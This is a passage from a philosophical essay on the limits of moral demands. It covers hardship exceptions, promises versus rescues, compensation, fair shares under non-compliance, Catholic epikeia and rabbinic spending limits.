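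Horton and Pummer both apply the argument to charity. A woman may be free to keep $5,000, but if she gives it away, she may be required to choose a charity that will save ten lives over one that will save one. The argument depends on both gifts burdening her equally. If she wants to support the hospice where her mother died, and would feel the loss of the money much more if it went elsewhere, the burdens differ and her attachment may justify a less effective gift. But many donors pick a charity because its leaflet arrived that morning, and they can't justify a less effective gift in this way.

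### Promises and rescues

In "Supererogation and Obligation" (1985), Frances Kamm found a similar puzzle about promises. In Muñoz's version, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way you pass a collapsing building, where you can save someone's life by letting the rubble crush your arms. You may keep your arms instead of saving the life, and you may save the life instead of keeping your promise. But you may not skip lunch without saving the life.

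Kamm's cases are puzzling because doing nothing can take precedence over the rescue, and the rescue over the promise, but doing nothing cannot take precedence over the promise. This suggests that "may take precedence over" is not a transitive relation. "At least as tall as" is transitive because if Ann is at least as tall as Bob, and Bob is at least as tall as Carol, then Ann is at least as tall as Carol.

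Muñoz points out that going to lunch would not crush your arms, so doing nothing spares you no harm compared with keeping the promise. Losing your arms helps to justify doing nothing only when the alternative is the rescue. A burden therefore has to be measured separately against each alternative, and a good excuse for missing the rescue may not excuse missing lunch.

This explanation is not enough when keeping the promise would be just as burdensome as the rescue. For example, a carpenter has agreed to fit a neighbour's kitchen for a fixed price, but timber has since become so expensive that she will lose $3,000 by finishing the job. Most people would say she has to finish it. Many would also say she need not give $3,000 to save the life of a stranger abroad. But if she can afford only one of these and abandons the kitchen to save the stranger, it's hard to say she has done wrong.

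Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, discusses a more violent example from Dale Dorsey. Gus spends an inheritance on a car when he could have used it to save ten people from death. Roy can save ten people only by assaulting Jerry. Stan wants to beat Jerry up and take his money to buy a car. Dorsey thinks that Gus may buy the car and Roy may assault Jerry, but Stan may not. The pattern would be the same with fewer people, as long as there were enough to justify Roy's assault, so it doesn't depend on whether Gus may let as many as ten people die for a car, which someone could reasonably doubt. Stan and Gus both stand to lose a car, so the difference between them must come from the duty not to harm, as it did for the nephew who could keep his savings but not kill his uncle.

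Kamm herself explains this by distinguishing two ways a requirement can be strong. It can require people to go to great lengths to meet it, or take precedence over many other considerations. The promise is stronger in the first way, and the rescue in the second. Muñoz objects that this gives the wrong answer if you could save two people with the same sacrifice as one. If the rescue of one person has a stronger justification than the lunch, anything that makes the rescue wrong should make the lunch wrong too. Yet the chance to save two people makes it wrong to save only one, while you may still keep your promise to have lunch. This objection counts against Kamm's explanation, but not against her judgements about the original cases.

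If those judgements are right, we can't decide which of two conflicting requirements gives way by comparing how much people are required to bear for each. Even if nobody has to lose $3,000 to save a stranger's life, and a life matters more than a kitchen, it doesn't follow that the carpenter need not lose $3,000 over a kitchen. She gave the neighbour her word, so he has a claim on her that the stranger lacks. Nor does the fact that she must bear more for the kitchen show that it matters more than the life.

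### One rescue after another

So far each person has faced only one choice. Permissions that seem generous in a single case can offer very little protection when the demands repeat. Suppose you must help whenever the benefit to someone else is more than ten times your own loss. With each rescue you lose 1 unit of welfare and another person gains 50, so you must make the first one. After a hundred rescues you have lost 100 units, but you must still make the next one, because you would again lose 1 and someone else would gain 50.

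Applying the ratio to the whole series does not help, because other people have now gained 5,000 units, far more than ten times your loss of 100. Both totals grow in proportion, so the benefit will always be fifty times your loss. You could stop only if the rescues became more burdensome as you went on, as donations usually do, and by then you might have lost nearly everything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of taking past sacrifices into account. One caps the total that morality can require of a person over her life. The other raises the ratio as she gives up more, applying across her whole life the idea that larger losses should get more weight. Suppose the cap is 200 units, and the rising ratio starts at ten and goes up by one for every 5 units she has already lost. The table shows what each rule requires of someone who has already made 200 rescues, losing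 1 unit in each.

| Rule | Another rescue costing 1 unit | A rescue costing 0.01 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of ten | Required | Required |
| Lifetime cap of 200 units | Optional | Optional |
| Rising ratio | Optional | Required |

After 200 rescues the rising ratio has reached fifty, so a benefit of 50 no longer obliges her to bear a cost of 1. But she must still make the cheaper rescue, because its benefit is 5,000 times its cost. The rising ratio is clearly better here than the cap, which would let her watch a child drown to save herself a dollar, just because she had been generous in the past.

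Letting the ratio rise with past sacrifice does not remove the difficulty entirely. If the ratio can rise without limit, it will eventually reach 5,000, and a sufficiently generous person will then be free to let a child drown to keep her clothes clean. The Encyclopedia's answer is to limit the increase, so that no amount of past sacrifice could excuse her from saving a life at minimal sacrifice. But if the ratio stops at 1,000, for instance, she can never refuse a rescue that requires a sacrifice of only 0.01 units, and a million of them would add up to 10,000 units. A limit still seems preferable, because rescues take time. Anyone who made them continually would soon be giving up sleep, work and friends, and the next rescue would no longer be a small sacrifice.

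A harder objection concerns the next child in line. He needs help as much as the first child did, and he has gained nothing from the earlier rescues. Why should his claim be weaker because he came late? One answer is that his claim is just as strong, but helping him would now add to a large sacrifice. This is convincing if the rescuer's past losses still affect her life, but less so if she has fully recovered, since it is then less obvious that those losses should count.

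Past conduct can also increase what a person owes. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone who has repeatedly and wrongly refused to help when the benefit was well over ten times the burden may now have to help when it is only nine times the burden. People who take up charity work in retirement after a career spent mostly on themselves may be responding to such a debt. This debt must have a limit too, since even a very selfish life doesn't create a duty to die for two strangers.

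Portmore gives an example of how refusals can add up. Carlos has promised to visit his grandmother in hospital at least twice during the week. He goes on Tuesday and then gets too busy to go again. He didn't have to go on Tuesday in particular, and it was good that he did, but he still hasn't kept his promise. He was free to stay away on any one day only if he went often enough on the others. If beneficence is an imperfect duty, it may work in the same way, so that a man with a good reason to give nothing this year can't excuse himself every year.

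### Compensation

If the carpenter abandons the kitchen to save a life, she should at least return her neighbour's deposit. In Joel Feinberg's example of a similar debt, a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. He is justified in doing so, but hardly anyone thinks he may go home without paying for what he used. Feinberg took this to show that the owner still had rights over the cabin, even though the backpacker was justified in infringing them. If the owner had lost those rights, it would be unclear why the backpacker owed him anything.

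The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew had finished, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour, and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night, and a jury put the damage to the dock at $500.

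The judges agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship, but they still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the ropes had snapped without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another boat, the owner would have owed nothing. The judges compared the shipowner to a starving man who takes food. He may be free of moral guilt, but he should pay for the food when he can.

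Judge Lewis dissented because he thought that if the ship was lawfully at the dock when the storm broke and the captain could not prudently leave, the damage was an inevitable accident and nobody's fault. He was right about fault, but someone still had to bear the loss, and the crew had chosen to put it on the dock's owners. A better argument for the shipowner is that the dock's owners had invited the ship and charged for a safe mooring, so their fee might be expected to cover storms. The cabin's owner had made no such arrangement with the hiker.

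There is also an economic argument for making the shipowner pay. A captain who knows that his employer will have to pay for damage to the dock has a reason to stay only if staying saves more than it destroys. If he expects to do $500 of damage, he will stay to protect a ship worth $50,000, but not to avoid $300 of scratches to the ship. Without the duty to pay, he might stay in both cases.

Feinberg's explanation does not settle who should pay. Suppose a passer-by breaks into the cabin to shelter an unconscious stranger. The passer-by infringes the owner's rights, but it seems fairer for the stranger, who got the benefit, to pay for the door. The court made a similar point, that an owner must receive compensation when public necessity requires taking private property. But a benefit alone does not create a debt. A captain who shelters behind someone's headland gains from it but takes nothing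 from the owner. A debt seems to arise when someone avoids a loss by imposing it on a person who had a right not to bear it.

This would explain why the man who keeps his arms does not owe the children's parents compensation. Their loss is far greater than the dock owners', but he did not save his arms by using anything that belonged to them or their children. This relies on the distinction between harming and failing to aid, so a consequentialist will want a different explanation. She could say that a duty to compensate everyone we fail to rescue would be impossible to administer and would bankrupt most of us.

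A duty to pay can be a burden too, as the judges recognised when they let the starving man wait until he had the money. In other cases payment cannot make up for the harm. The woman in the well who vaporises the falling man cannot compensate him, though she might owe his family something. Feinberg's reasoning suggests that she does if the man kept his right to life, as Jonathan Quong believes. If he lost it by falling towards her, as Judith Jarvis Thomson believes, she owes them no compensation.

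## Self-made burdens and other people's non-compliance

People cause many of the burdens that they or others complain about, unlike the storm that trapped the Reynolds at its dock. Two people can face the same loss and have very different claims to an exception, depending on who caused it. A man who has gambled away his wages has a weaker excuse for not paying his rent than a man whose employer has gone bankrupt. A fisher who would go broke by keeping to a catch limit seems to have a better excuse if the only reason is that all the other fishers ignore the limit.

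### Promises and the prerogative

Scheffler tentatively suggests ("it might be said") that people who make a promise forfeit the prerogative, and he extends this to any voluntary act that creates a special obligation. On this view, a person may neglect such an obligation when doing so serves the general interest, but not when it serves only her own. Scheffler adds that the forfeiture hardly threatens anyone's integrity, because it covers only obligations that people have brought on themselves.

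The carpenter agreed to fit a kitchen for a fixed price before timber prices rose. Suppose that finishing the job would lower her welfare by 30 units, that abandoning it would lower her neighbour's by 40, and that M is 10. With the prerogative, her loss counts as 300, so she may walk away. Without it, her loss of 30 is smaller than his loss of 40, so she must finish. The second result seems right, since a fixed price is meant to settle in advance who bears the risk of rising timber prices.

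But suppose the neighbour would lose only 20 units. Abandoning the kitchen would then have the better outcome, so Scheffler's theory permits it. Most people would say that she must still finish the job unless her neighbour releases her, so a promise seems to do more than cancel a privilege, perhaps by also strengthening the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect for parents. If a woman may prefer one unit of her own good to ten units for a stranger, and her duty to her child is five times as strong, she may prefer that unit to only two for her child. If a promise made the carpenter's duty twenty times as strong, her neighbour's 20 units would count as 400 against her 300, and she would have to finish. She would still not have to risk her life for the kitchen, because that loss would outweigh the strengthened duty.

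### Wrongdoers and people who create danger

A thief has not promised his victim anything, but he still cannot easily use the burden of restitution as an excuse. Suppose he steals $5,000 and spends it on a holiday, so that repaying it will take two years of evening shifts. If that burden reduced his debt, he would gain by spending the money quickly, and his victim would be paying for the holiday. The burden can still affect how he repays. He may feed his children first and pay in instalments, and he need not sell a kidney. In German contract law, the effort expected of a debtor also depends partly on whether he was at fault.

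People also bring burdens on themselves without doing anything wrong. A couple with a large mortgage have less to spare for charity than if they had bought a smaller house. It would be harsh to ignore their mortgage altogether, since nobody can plan a life around every future appeal. The case is different when people knew about the requirement before they chose. A company that builds a factory on a river, knowing that the law requires filters, can't later complain that it spent the money for them on the building.

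The same idea has more force when someone's life is in danger. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish contribution-based responsibilities, which people have because they contribute to a harm, from assistance-based ones, which they have because they are able to help. Their paper *The Implications of Failing to Assist* (2014) discusses Bill, who comes across a child in danger. If Bill had a contribution-based duty to the child, they say, other people could in principle compel him to make large sacrifices to save her, and could even harm him if necessary. If he is an innocent bystander, he must still make some sacrifice, but how much others may force him to sacrifice is controversial.

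Victor Tadros defends a similar view in *The Ends of Harm* (2011), arguing that people who wrongfully endanger others must bear a much greater burden to protect them than a bystander must. He bases a theory of punishment partly on this duty. Frowe's bystander need not lose a leg to save a drowning man, but if he had pushed the man in, hardly anyone would accept the loss of a leg as an excuse for not saving him.

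Jeff McMahan thinks that a person can be liable to bear such costs without being at fault. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to do something she knew carried a small risk to others, while the pedestrian did not choose to be in the car's path. McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may kill her in self-defence if there is no other way to survive. He does not say the same of a man whom the wind blows down a well, because that man did not choose to do anything.

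McMahan's reason is strong enough to break a tie between two people who both stand to lose their lives, but it is less clear that it can require the driver to bear a much larger loss than the pedestrian would. The pedestrian probably drives too, or at least eats food that came by road, so he has accepted the benefits of a practice that occasionally kills people. If the driver could save the pedestrian's leg only by steering off a cliff, her small share of responsibility would not seem to require her to do so. People should presumably have to bear more when they are more responsible for the danger, so a careful driver owes more than a bystander and much less than someone who aims a car at a crowd.

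Barry and Øverland also argue that a bystander can increase what he owes by refusing to help. Suppose Bill could have pulled the child out while only getting his shoes wet, but he walked on. When he comes back, the current has carried her to the rocks, and saving her will break his leg. On their view, the burden he must now bear to help her can be considerably greater than at first, and others may use proportionate force to make him bear it. According to the review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think that failing to help makes a bystander a contributor to the harm, and that he must bear more after each further failure.

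The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that Bill contributed to a drowning by walking past it, which seems an odd thing to say. The child had a claim to an easy rescue, and it is Bill's fault that only a hard one is left. Barry and Øverland apply their argument to rich people's duties to the poor. This is difficult because many of the people whom a donor failed to help ten years ago have died or are no longer poor, and the people who need her money now may never have had a claim that she ignored. The argument applies most clearly to lasting relationships, such as that between tenants and a landlord who refused to repair their damp flat when the repair was cheap and still refuses.

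### Murphy's fair shares

Liam Murphy holds that when some people fail to comply with a principle of beneficence, it should not demand more of those who have done their part. In Mulgan's formulation, each person should do as much good as possible, but nobody has to sacrifice more than would be best if everyone complied. Up to that limit, people must do the most good they can, and they may choose to go beyond it.

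White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, sets out Murphy's argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If a principle of beneficence distributes its effects fairly when everyone complies, it also gives each person a fair share of responsibility in those circumstances.
2. That share is the person's fair share even when others do not comply.
3. Nobody should have to take on more than a fair share.
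4. A principle that demands more when others default makes some people take on more than a fair share.
5. So a principle must not demand more when others default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a case from Tadros's *Permissibility in a World of Wrongdoing* (2016). You and another person can save someone's life by paying a total of $20. Each of you should pay $10, but the other person refuses. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to pay the full $20, so you may let someone die to avoid paying an extra $10. A prerogative would not excuse you from paying, because $20 is a trivial loss compared with a life, regardless of how the two of you should have split the cost.

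White locates the mistake in step 3. If you pay $20, the person who refused to pay has treated you unfairly, but it does not follow that the duty to save the life is unfair. White adds that if you do not make up the shortfall, the loss falls on the person who needs help, who has at least as good a complaint as you do. Murphy answers a related objection by saying that victims may end up worse off, but nobody has required them to take on other people's responsibilities. White replies that this misses the victims' complaint, which is that a better-off person is allowed to leave them with the loss, not that they have to do too much.

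Anja Karnein, whom White cites, distinguishes what people owe to those in need from what they owe to each other as fellow rescuers. This distinction suggests a sensible way to deal with the $20. You owe the dying person the rescue, and the other rescuer owes you $10. You may ask him for it afterwards, and perhaps a court should make him pay. Fairness still matters when the rescuers divide the $20 between them.

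Mulgan raises a different problem, about how disasters begin. If a famine results from a natural drought, full compliance would mean a worldwide relief effort to which each rich person had to give a share. But suppose merchants caused the famine by hoarding grain, or rich countries caused it by ignoring the warnings. If everyone had complied, there would have been no famine, so each person's share of the relief would be zero. Murphy replies that some disasters come from breaches of separate rules against violence and theft, which do not count as failures of beneficence. This reply may work for soldiers who burn crops, but Mulgan points out that it doesn't work for the hoarders or the negligent countries unless we add rules against charging hungry people the full price and against giving too little to charity. Those rules would then require most of what the duty of beneficence was meant to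 require.

Murphy sees beneficence as a joint project in which each person aims to promote the good with others. Mulgan finds this attractive when the people who contribute are also the people who benefit. Suppose six tenants share a staircase and agree to take turns cleaning it, but three of them never do. The other three can reasonably refuse to do more than their share, because the defaulters have to live with the dirt too. But when a donor stops at her share, the loss falls on a starving child who has not defaulted on anything.

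The fair-share view is also hard to extend to duties not to harm. If one factory keeps its waste out of the river while nine others dump theirs, its owner is only refraining from poisoning people, which he would have to do even if the others did the same. He isn't taking on any of their share. He could fairly object if the town asked him to clean up the others' waste, but that would be a duty to aid.

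### Hobbes on keeping rules alone

The factory owner may have a better argument if honest businesses cannot survive in his town. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). His "laws of nature" are rules, such as keeping agreements, that help people preserve themselves by living in peace. Hobbes argues that someone who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others and bring about his own ruin. The rules cannot require this, because their purpose is self-preservation. A person must always want everyone to follow them, but he has to act on them only when he has enough security that others will too.

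Hobbes's argument excuses people from a rule only when following it would ruin them, whereas most businesses that cite their competitors' bad behaviour would merely make less money. Hobbes also says that a person who has enough security and still breaks the rules is seeking war instead of peace. He thought a strong government provided that security by punishing people who break agreements, so his argument does not excuse a shopkeeper who can go to the police and the courts.

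The argument also assumes that the rules exist to protect the person who follows them. But a rule against poisoning a river protects the people downstream, who need it just as much when obeying it would bankrupt a factory. Hobbes held that before there is a government everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, so he would not have thought outsiders had a valid complaint. Few people now accept that premise. Without it, the argument justifies a farmer who lives among thieves in locking his barn and refusing to hand over his grain before he is paid, but not in robbing a traveller who has stolen nothing.

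### Too costly, useless or unfair

A person who says "nobody else is doing it" may mean that complying alone would be too burdensome for her, would achieve nothing, or would be unfair. These claims often occur together, but each can be true without the others, and they justify different responses.

| Claim about complying alone | Clear example | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much | A builder will lose his firm if he does not bribe inspectors as his rivals do | The smallest departure that avoids the ruin, if the requirement is one that so large a burden can outweigh |
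| It achieves nothing | A fisher with a good second income leaves fish in the sea, and other boats catch them the same week | Dropping the useless step and doing something that would help |
| It is unfair | One rescuer pays $20 because another refuses to pay $10 | A claim for repayment, or refusing extra work if the defaulters will bear the loss |

The builder is making an ordinary claim of burden. Losing his firm this way is as serious as losing it to a fire, and he has to weigh that loss against what his compliance would protect. If the bribe only gets a sound building its certificate on time, the loss of the firm may be enough to justify or at least excuse paying it. If the bribe makes an inspector overlook a weak roof, the builder's loss does not justify the danger to the people under it, and the number of other firms that build weak roofs is irrelevant to their complaint.

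The fisher claims that the limit exists to protect the stock and that her compliance doesn't protect it. She could say this even if leaving the fish were no burden to her. But the less good her compliance does, the smaller the burden needed to excuse her. If M is 10 and her restraint would do other people only 0.1 units of good, Scheffler's rule releases her once she would lose more than 0.01 units. This makes her claim tempting, but it needs checking. One boat among 200 makes a small difference to the stock, which can add up, across everyone who depends on the fish, to more than the boat's owner loses.

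Unfairness does not increase a rescuer's loss. If she pays $20, she is $20 poorer whether someone else refused to pay or there was no one else to pay. The refusal gives her a grievance, but no further reason to let anyone die.

All three claims would lose their force if everyone complied. A person who makes any of them sincerely therefore has reason to want joint compliance, and working for it is usually much less burdensome than complying alone. The fisher can vote for an enforceable quota, report her catch honestly and promise to keep to the limit if, say, 150 of the 200 boats do the same. This promise places no burden on her if the others refuse. Hobbes himself thought that people must seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it, and must be willing to give up some of their freedom when others are willing too. So someone who may depart from a rule because others ignore it generally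 still has a duty to help bring about the conditions under which she would have to keep it.

This duty also gives other people a way to judge whether she means it. If the fisher says she would gladly stop if the others did, but then campaigns against the quota, the other boats are not what is stopping her. But if every owner promises to stop only after the other 199 have, nobody will stop. And if each owner decides for himself whether the others have complied, he will be tempted to notice their lapses more readily than his own. A conditional promise is more useful if it specifies how many others must comply and who will count them. This also applies to the clauses about competitors in some AI companies' safety policies.

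### "If I do not, someone else will"

The case for Williams's chemist George taking the weapons job was that a keener man would otherwise get it. Many people argue similarly in less dramatic situations. A printer who gets an order for fraudulent share certificates says that refusing would be useless, because the shop across the road would print them, and that it would also lose him the money.

For a duty to aid, this kind of argument can be sound. If a strong swimmer has already reached the drowning child, you may stay on the bank, because the purpose of the duty was to get the child out. But the argument works only if someone else really will act, and if everyone in a crowd assumes this, the child may drown. One remedy is to make a particular person responsible. In White's example, a lifeguard and some beachgoers all fail to notice a drowning swimmer. The death is the lifeguard's fault in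 a way that it isn't theirs, because his role requires him to prevent such deaths or have an adequate reason for not doing so. He could not excuse himself by saying that a beachgoer might have noticed.

The argument works much less well for duties not to harm. Suppose ten burglars each plan to rob the same house, and each knows that if he stays at home another will go. Each man's burglary will then make no difference to the owner. If that made it permissible, she would lose her savings without anyone having wronged her. It is more plausible that the burglar who goes wrongs her, and that the other nine's willingness to go does not excuse him. The argument succeeds more easily in a theory without agent-centred restrictions. If a cousin is certain to kill the rich uncle tonight anyway, the uncle loses nothing more when the nephew does it first, so under Scheffler's original rule there is no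 loss to weigh against the inheritance.

The factual claim that someone else would print the certificates is also often weaker than it sounds. The shop across the road may be busy, charge more or have an apprentice who talks to the police. Suppose that the fraud will reduce its victims' welfare by 1,000 units and that there is a 90% chance that someone else will print the certificates if the printer refuses. By refusing, he prevents an expected loss of 100 units. If he would lose 5 units by turning down the order, even an M of 10 does not let him accept it. He also does not know that the chance is 90%. He has an interest in thinking it high, and the other shop's owner may be reasoning the same way about him.

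George's argument for taking the job is better than the printer's, because he expects to reduce the harm rather than leave it unchanged. For the same reason, he is not asking for an exception because of the burden. He dislikes the work, so refusing would suit him, apart from the salary. If he accepts in order to slow the research, he must actually slow it, by working less effectively than the man he replaced and leaving if he finds that he can't. A chemist who gives George's reason and then works hard for a promotion is in the same position as the printer.

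## Hardship exceptions in religious and civil law

Scheffler could leave M without a value, but a priest or a judge has to tell a particular person whether a rule still binds him. Religious and civil lawyers have therefore had to specify what kind of burden excuses a person from a rule, and how large it must be.

### Grave difficulty in Catholic law

Catholic moral theologians have long taught that positive law does not bind in grave difficulty. Positive law is law laid down by an authority, such as the Church's rules on fasting, as distinct from natural law, the moral requirements that people can discover by reason. Werts, in *The Cessation of Invalidation in Grave Difficulty*, derives the rule from the purpose of legislation. A law has to serve the common good, and a law that people can keep only with unreasonable hardship harms the community. Theologians call such hardship "moral impossibility",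 meaning that the person could physically comply, but the burden is more than anyone may demand of him for the sake of that law.

Since every law burdens somebody, Werts distinguishes two sources of difficulty. Intrinsic difficulty is what the law must impose to achieve its purpose, and people have to accept it even if doing so takes heroism. Extrinsic difficulty comes from the circumstances of a particular case, and only this kind can suspend the law. A fast is supposed to make people hungry, so hunger is no reason to eat. But a roofer who would faint on his ladder can be excused, because the fast can achieve its purpose without putting him in that danger. York's village guard would get no exception under this rule, because the danger of blowing the horn is part of keeping watch.

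It is less clear whether a burden is intrinsic to a law when the law burdens some people more than others. A rule that closes shops on Sunday costs every shopkeeper a day's takings, but it costs far more in a village that holds its weekly market on Sunday. Whether the extra loss is intrinsic depends on whether the legislator meant to stop markets, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

An extrinsic difficulty must also be proportionate to the good that departing from the law would sacrifice, so the burden must be heavier when the law is more important. Werts points out that a law can usually achieve its purpose if people keep it in ordinary circumstances, so a single departure in a hard case may sacrifice very little.

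The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez worked out much of this doctrine in the early seventeenth century under the heading of epikeia. This was Aristotle's term for correcting a law when its general wording gives the wrong result in an unusual case. The theologian Cajetan had allowed epikeia only where obeying the law would be wrong. According to Rodríguez Luño, Suárez found this too rigid and added two further grounds. Curran, in *Epikeia*, summarises the resulting list:

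1. Obeying the law would be sinful. The person must then depart from it.
2. Obeying would take heroism or effort out of proportion to the law's purpose. The person may then depart from it.
3. The circumstances suggest that the legislator did not intend to bind people in such a case. Here too the person may depart from it.

Suárez illustrated the last two grounds with fasting. A gravely ill man need not fast, because the Church has no power to make him. A man who is only somewhat weak is also excused, because people assume that the Church, out of kindness, did not want to require it of him, though it could have.

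Werts thinks it is usually unnecessary to say which of these two grounds applies, since the obligation ceases either way. The distinction matters, though, if the legislator can be asked. A bishop who announces that mildly weak people must fast removes the third ground but not the second. The third ground also depends on having a legislator whose wishes deserve respect. Virt (2013), in *Moral Norms and the Forgotten Virtue of Epikeia in the Pastoral Care*, recalls that in 1940 the Munich theologian Rudolf Egenter denied that epikeia means following the legislator's intention, which was dangerous to publish in Germany while Hitler was the legislator.

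Suárez held that a law stops binding in a particular case only if obeying it would be harmful or too burdensome, not merely useless. Pérez (2017), in *La epiqueya en la visión de Francisco Suárez*, reports his warning that countless absurdities would follow if uselessness were enough, because people who felt no need of fasting could excuse themselves from it. He thought there was always a more general reason to obey, which was the value of everyone's keeping the same rules. This is stricter than some modern accounts. O'Rourke (2008), in *Canon Law*, illustrates epikeia with a driver who meets a red light at five in the morning, when there is no traffic, and asks whether driving on would necessarily be harmful. By Suárez's standard the driver has to wait, since waiting hardly burdens him. O'Rourke himself recommends extreme caution, because all laws are burdens and people may appeal to epikeia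 to escape any of them.

The danger of self-serving judgement also explains the rules about who decides. Aquinas discussed a city that has to open its gates, against the letter of the law, to save its defenders. In the passage that Rodríguez Luño quotes, Aquinas says ordinary citizens may decide this for themselves only if the danger is too sudden to consult a superior. Otherwise they must ask the ruler, who has the authority to grant a dispensation. Curran describes a similar rule for doubtful cases. If it is only probable that the legislator did not mean to bind a person, that person may not rely on epikeia while still able to ask.

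### Why natural law has no hardship exception

Neither Suárez nor Werts lets a burden release anyone from natural law. In *¿Cabe aplicar la equidad a la ley natural?*, García-Huidobro (2010) explains that, for Suárez, human laws need correction because legislators use general words and cannot foresee every case. Natural law consists of what right reason requires in the actual circumstances, so it has no faulty wording to correct. When a natural requirement seems to have an exception, we have stated it too briefly. For example, we say that people must return what others leave in their care, but reason never required anyone to return a sword to an owner who has lost his mind. Suárez reasons the same way about a starving man who takes food. The man does not steal, because in such extreme need goods are common to all and the owner cannot reasonably object.

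Anyone can rewrite an exception as part of the rule, and Alphonsus Liguori, an influential eighteenth-century moral theologian, was willing to speak of epikeia even in natural law, if the circumstances remove what is bad about the act. Suárez's approach still differs in more than wording, because it restricts which burdens can matter. A change in the act itself, such as the owner's madness, can make a requirement inapplicable, but severe hardship to the agent alone cannot. Suárez assumed that lying is wrong in itself, and concluded that no outside necessity could ever permit it. The woman who gives false evidence because a gang has threatened to burn down her house would have no exception, though a priest might judge her leniently.

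Suárez also held that requirements to act are always in force but do not apply at every moment. A teacher has a duty to study, for example, but does not have to study when he needs sleep. Prohibitions on what is bad in itself, however, apply at every moment. A burden can therefore help settle when a person must act on a natural duty to help others, but a natural duty not to harm them applies whatever the burden.

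### Marriage without a priest

The hardest cases for the grave-difficulty rule came from marriage law. For centuries a couple could marry validly in secret, just by consenting. In the sixteenth century the Council of Trent complained that men were leaving wives they had married in secret and publicly marrying other women, and that the Church could not judge what was hidden from it. Prohibiting secret marriages had failed, so the Council's decree *Tametsi* made marriages invalid unless the couple married before their parish priest and witnesses.

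Suárez thought that epikeia could not help a couple who had no priest to marry them, because it can release a person from an obligation but cannot give him a legal power that he lacks. Werts replies that people already have the power to marry by nature, and that the decree requiring a priest is an obstacle that disappears if the decree does not apply.

The authorities in Rome had reached the same result soon after Suárez's book appeared. Persecution in Japan from 1614 left many Christians without priests, and some married without one. The missionaries asked whether the pope could grant a dispensation so that these couples would not have to renew their consent. The reply, which Urban VIII approved in July 1625, was that the couples needed no dispensation. The decree had not bound them in those circumstances, so their marriages had been valid from the start, provided that at least two witnesses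 were present. Pius VI later took the same view of marriages in France during the Revolution, when parishes had lost their lawful priests.

Theologians concluded from these rulings that an exception required a difficulty that was serious, fairly lasting, common to the whole community, and known to everyone. The couple still had to follow as much of the prescribed form as they could, so they needed the two witnesses. Witnesses were easy to find, and they served the decree's main purpose because they could testify if the husband later denied the marriage.

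The requirement that the whole community be affected was hard to defend. The theologian Antonio Ballerini asked why a couple who could not reach a priest should be worse off because their neighbours could. The main argument for the exception was that people have a natural right to marry, and this right belongs to individuals. Opponents feared that private exceptions would make it uncertain who was married, the problem the Council of Trent had set out to solve. The Church took Ballerini's side in its first Code of Canon Law (1917), but reduced the uncertainty by fixing the conditions in writing.

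Under the current canon 1116 of the Code of Canon Law, a couple may marry before witnesses alone if they cannot reach an authorised minister without grave inconvenience and either one of them is in danger of death or they can prudently foresee that the situation will last a month. If some other priest or deacon is available, they must call him. Under canon 1121, the couple and the witnesses must report the marriage to the parish priest or bishop as soon as possible.

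In a related case, some theologians expected people to wait much longer than a month. Catholics also needed a dispensation to marry someone unbaptised, and in remote places there might be nobody else to marry. Werts cites Payen, a writer on marriage in mission countries, who thought that the right to marry did not excuse a Christian from waiting for the dispensation, even if a missionary came only every second year. Neither period follows obviously from the idea of grave difficulty. A fixed period does let couples know whether they qualify for an exception, though some who qualify could easily have waited.

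Fault also matters. Werts considers an unmarried couple who have lived together, with every opportunity to put things right, until one of them is dying. He says the Church has no duty to relax its marriage laws for them, because they caused the urgency themselves and the dying person can still repent. The Church may still choose to help, and Werts thinks it normally wants to. So people who are to blame for their own hardship may have to depend on the legislator's mercy when they would otherwise have had a claim to an exception.

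### A fifth of one's wealth

Rabbinic law distinguishes positive commandments, which require Jews to do something, such as taking up a citron at the festival of Sukkot, from prohibitions, such as the ban on working on the Sabbath. Moses Isserles, a leading Polish rabbi of the sixteenth century, ruled that nobody has to spend more than a fifth of his wealth to fulfil a positive commandment, but that he must give up everything he owns rather than break a prohibition. A poor man may therefore do without a citron if buying one would take more than a fifth of his wealth, while a merchant must let his whole stock spoil if he could save it only by working on the Sabbath.

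Under the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, a person may break nearly any prohibition, including the ban on Sabbath work, when the alternative is death. But a person must accept death rather than commit idolatry, murder or certain sexual offences, including incest and adultery. The permission is narrower in times of religious persecution, when breaking even a minor rule may amount to renouncing the faith.

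The limit of a fifth comes from an older rule about charity, which was meant to stop generous people from becoming poor and needing charity themselves. It is the kind of ceiling that some critics of consequentialism want, and it is easy to apply because a man with $50,000 knows he need not spend more than $10,000. But the limit does not depend on how much good the spending would do. The treatment of rescue partly makes up for this. The Bible forbids standing by while a neighbour's life is in danger, and because this is a prohibition, some authorities conclude that a rescuer may have to spend more than a fifth.

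The rabbinic contrast between commandments and prohibitions resembles the contrast between duties to aid and duties not to harm, but the two divide cases differently. Eating pork harms nobody, yet a Jew must give up all his money rather than eat it. Rescue is a form of aid, but failing to rescue someone can violate a prohibition. Only the rule about murder clearly rests on what the victim would lose. In the Talmud, a man ordered to kill or die is asked why he thinks his blood is redder than the other man's. This reasoning does not allow him to give his own life extra weight, and it is close to the reasoning English judges used when they refused to let fear of death excuse a murderer.

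### Necessity in the Ottoman civil code

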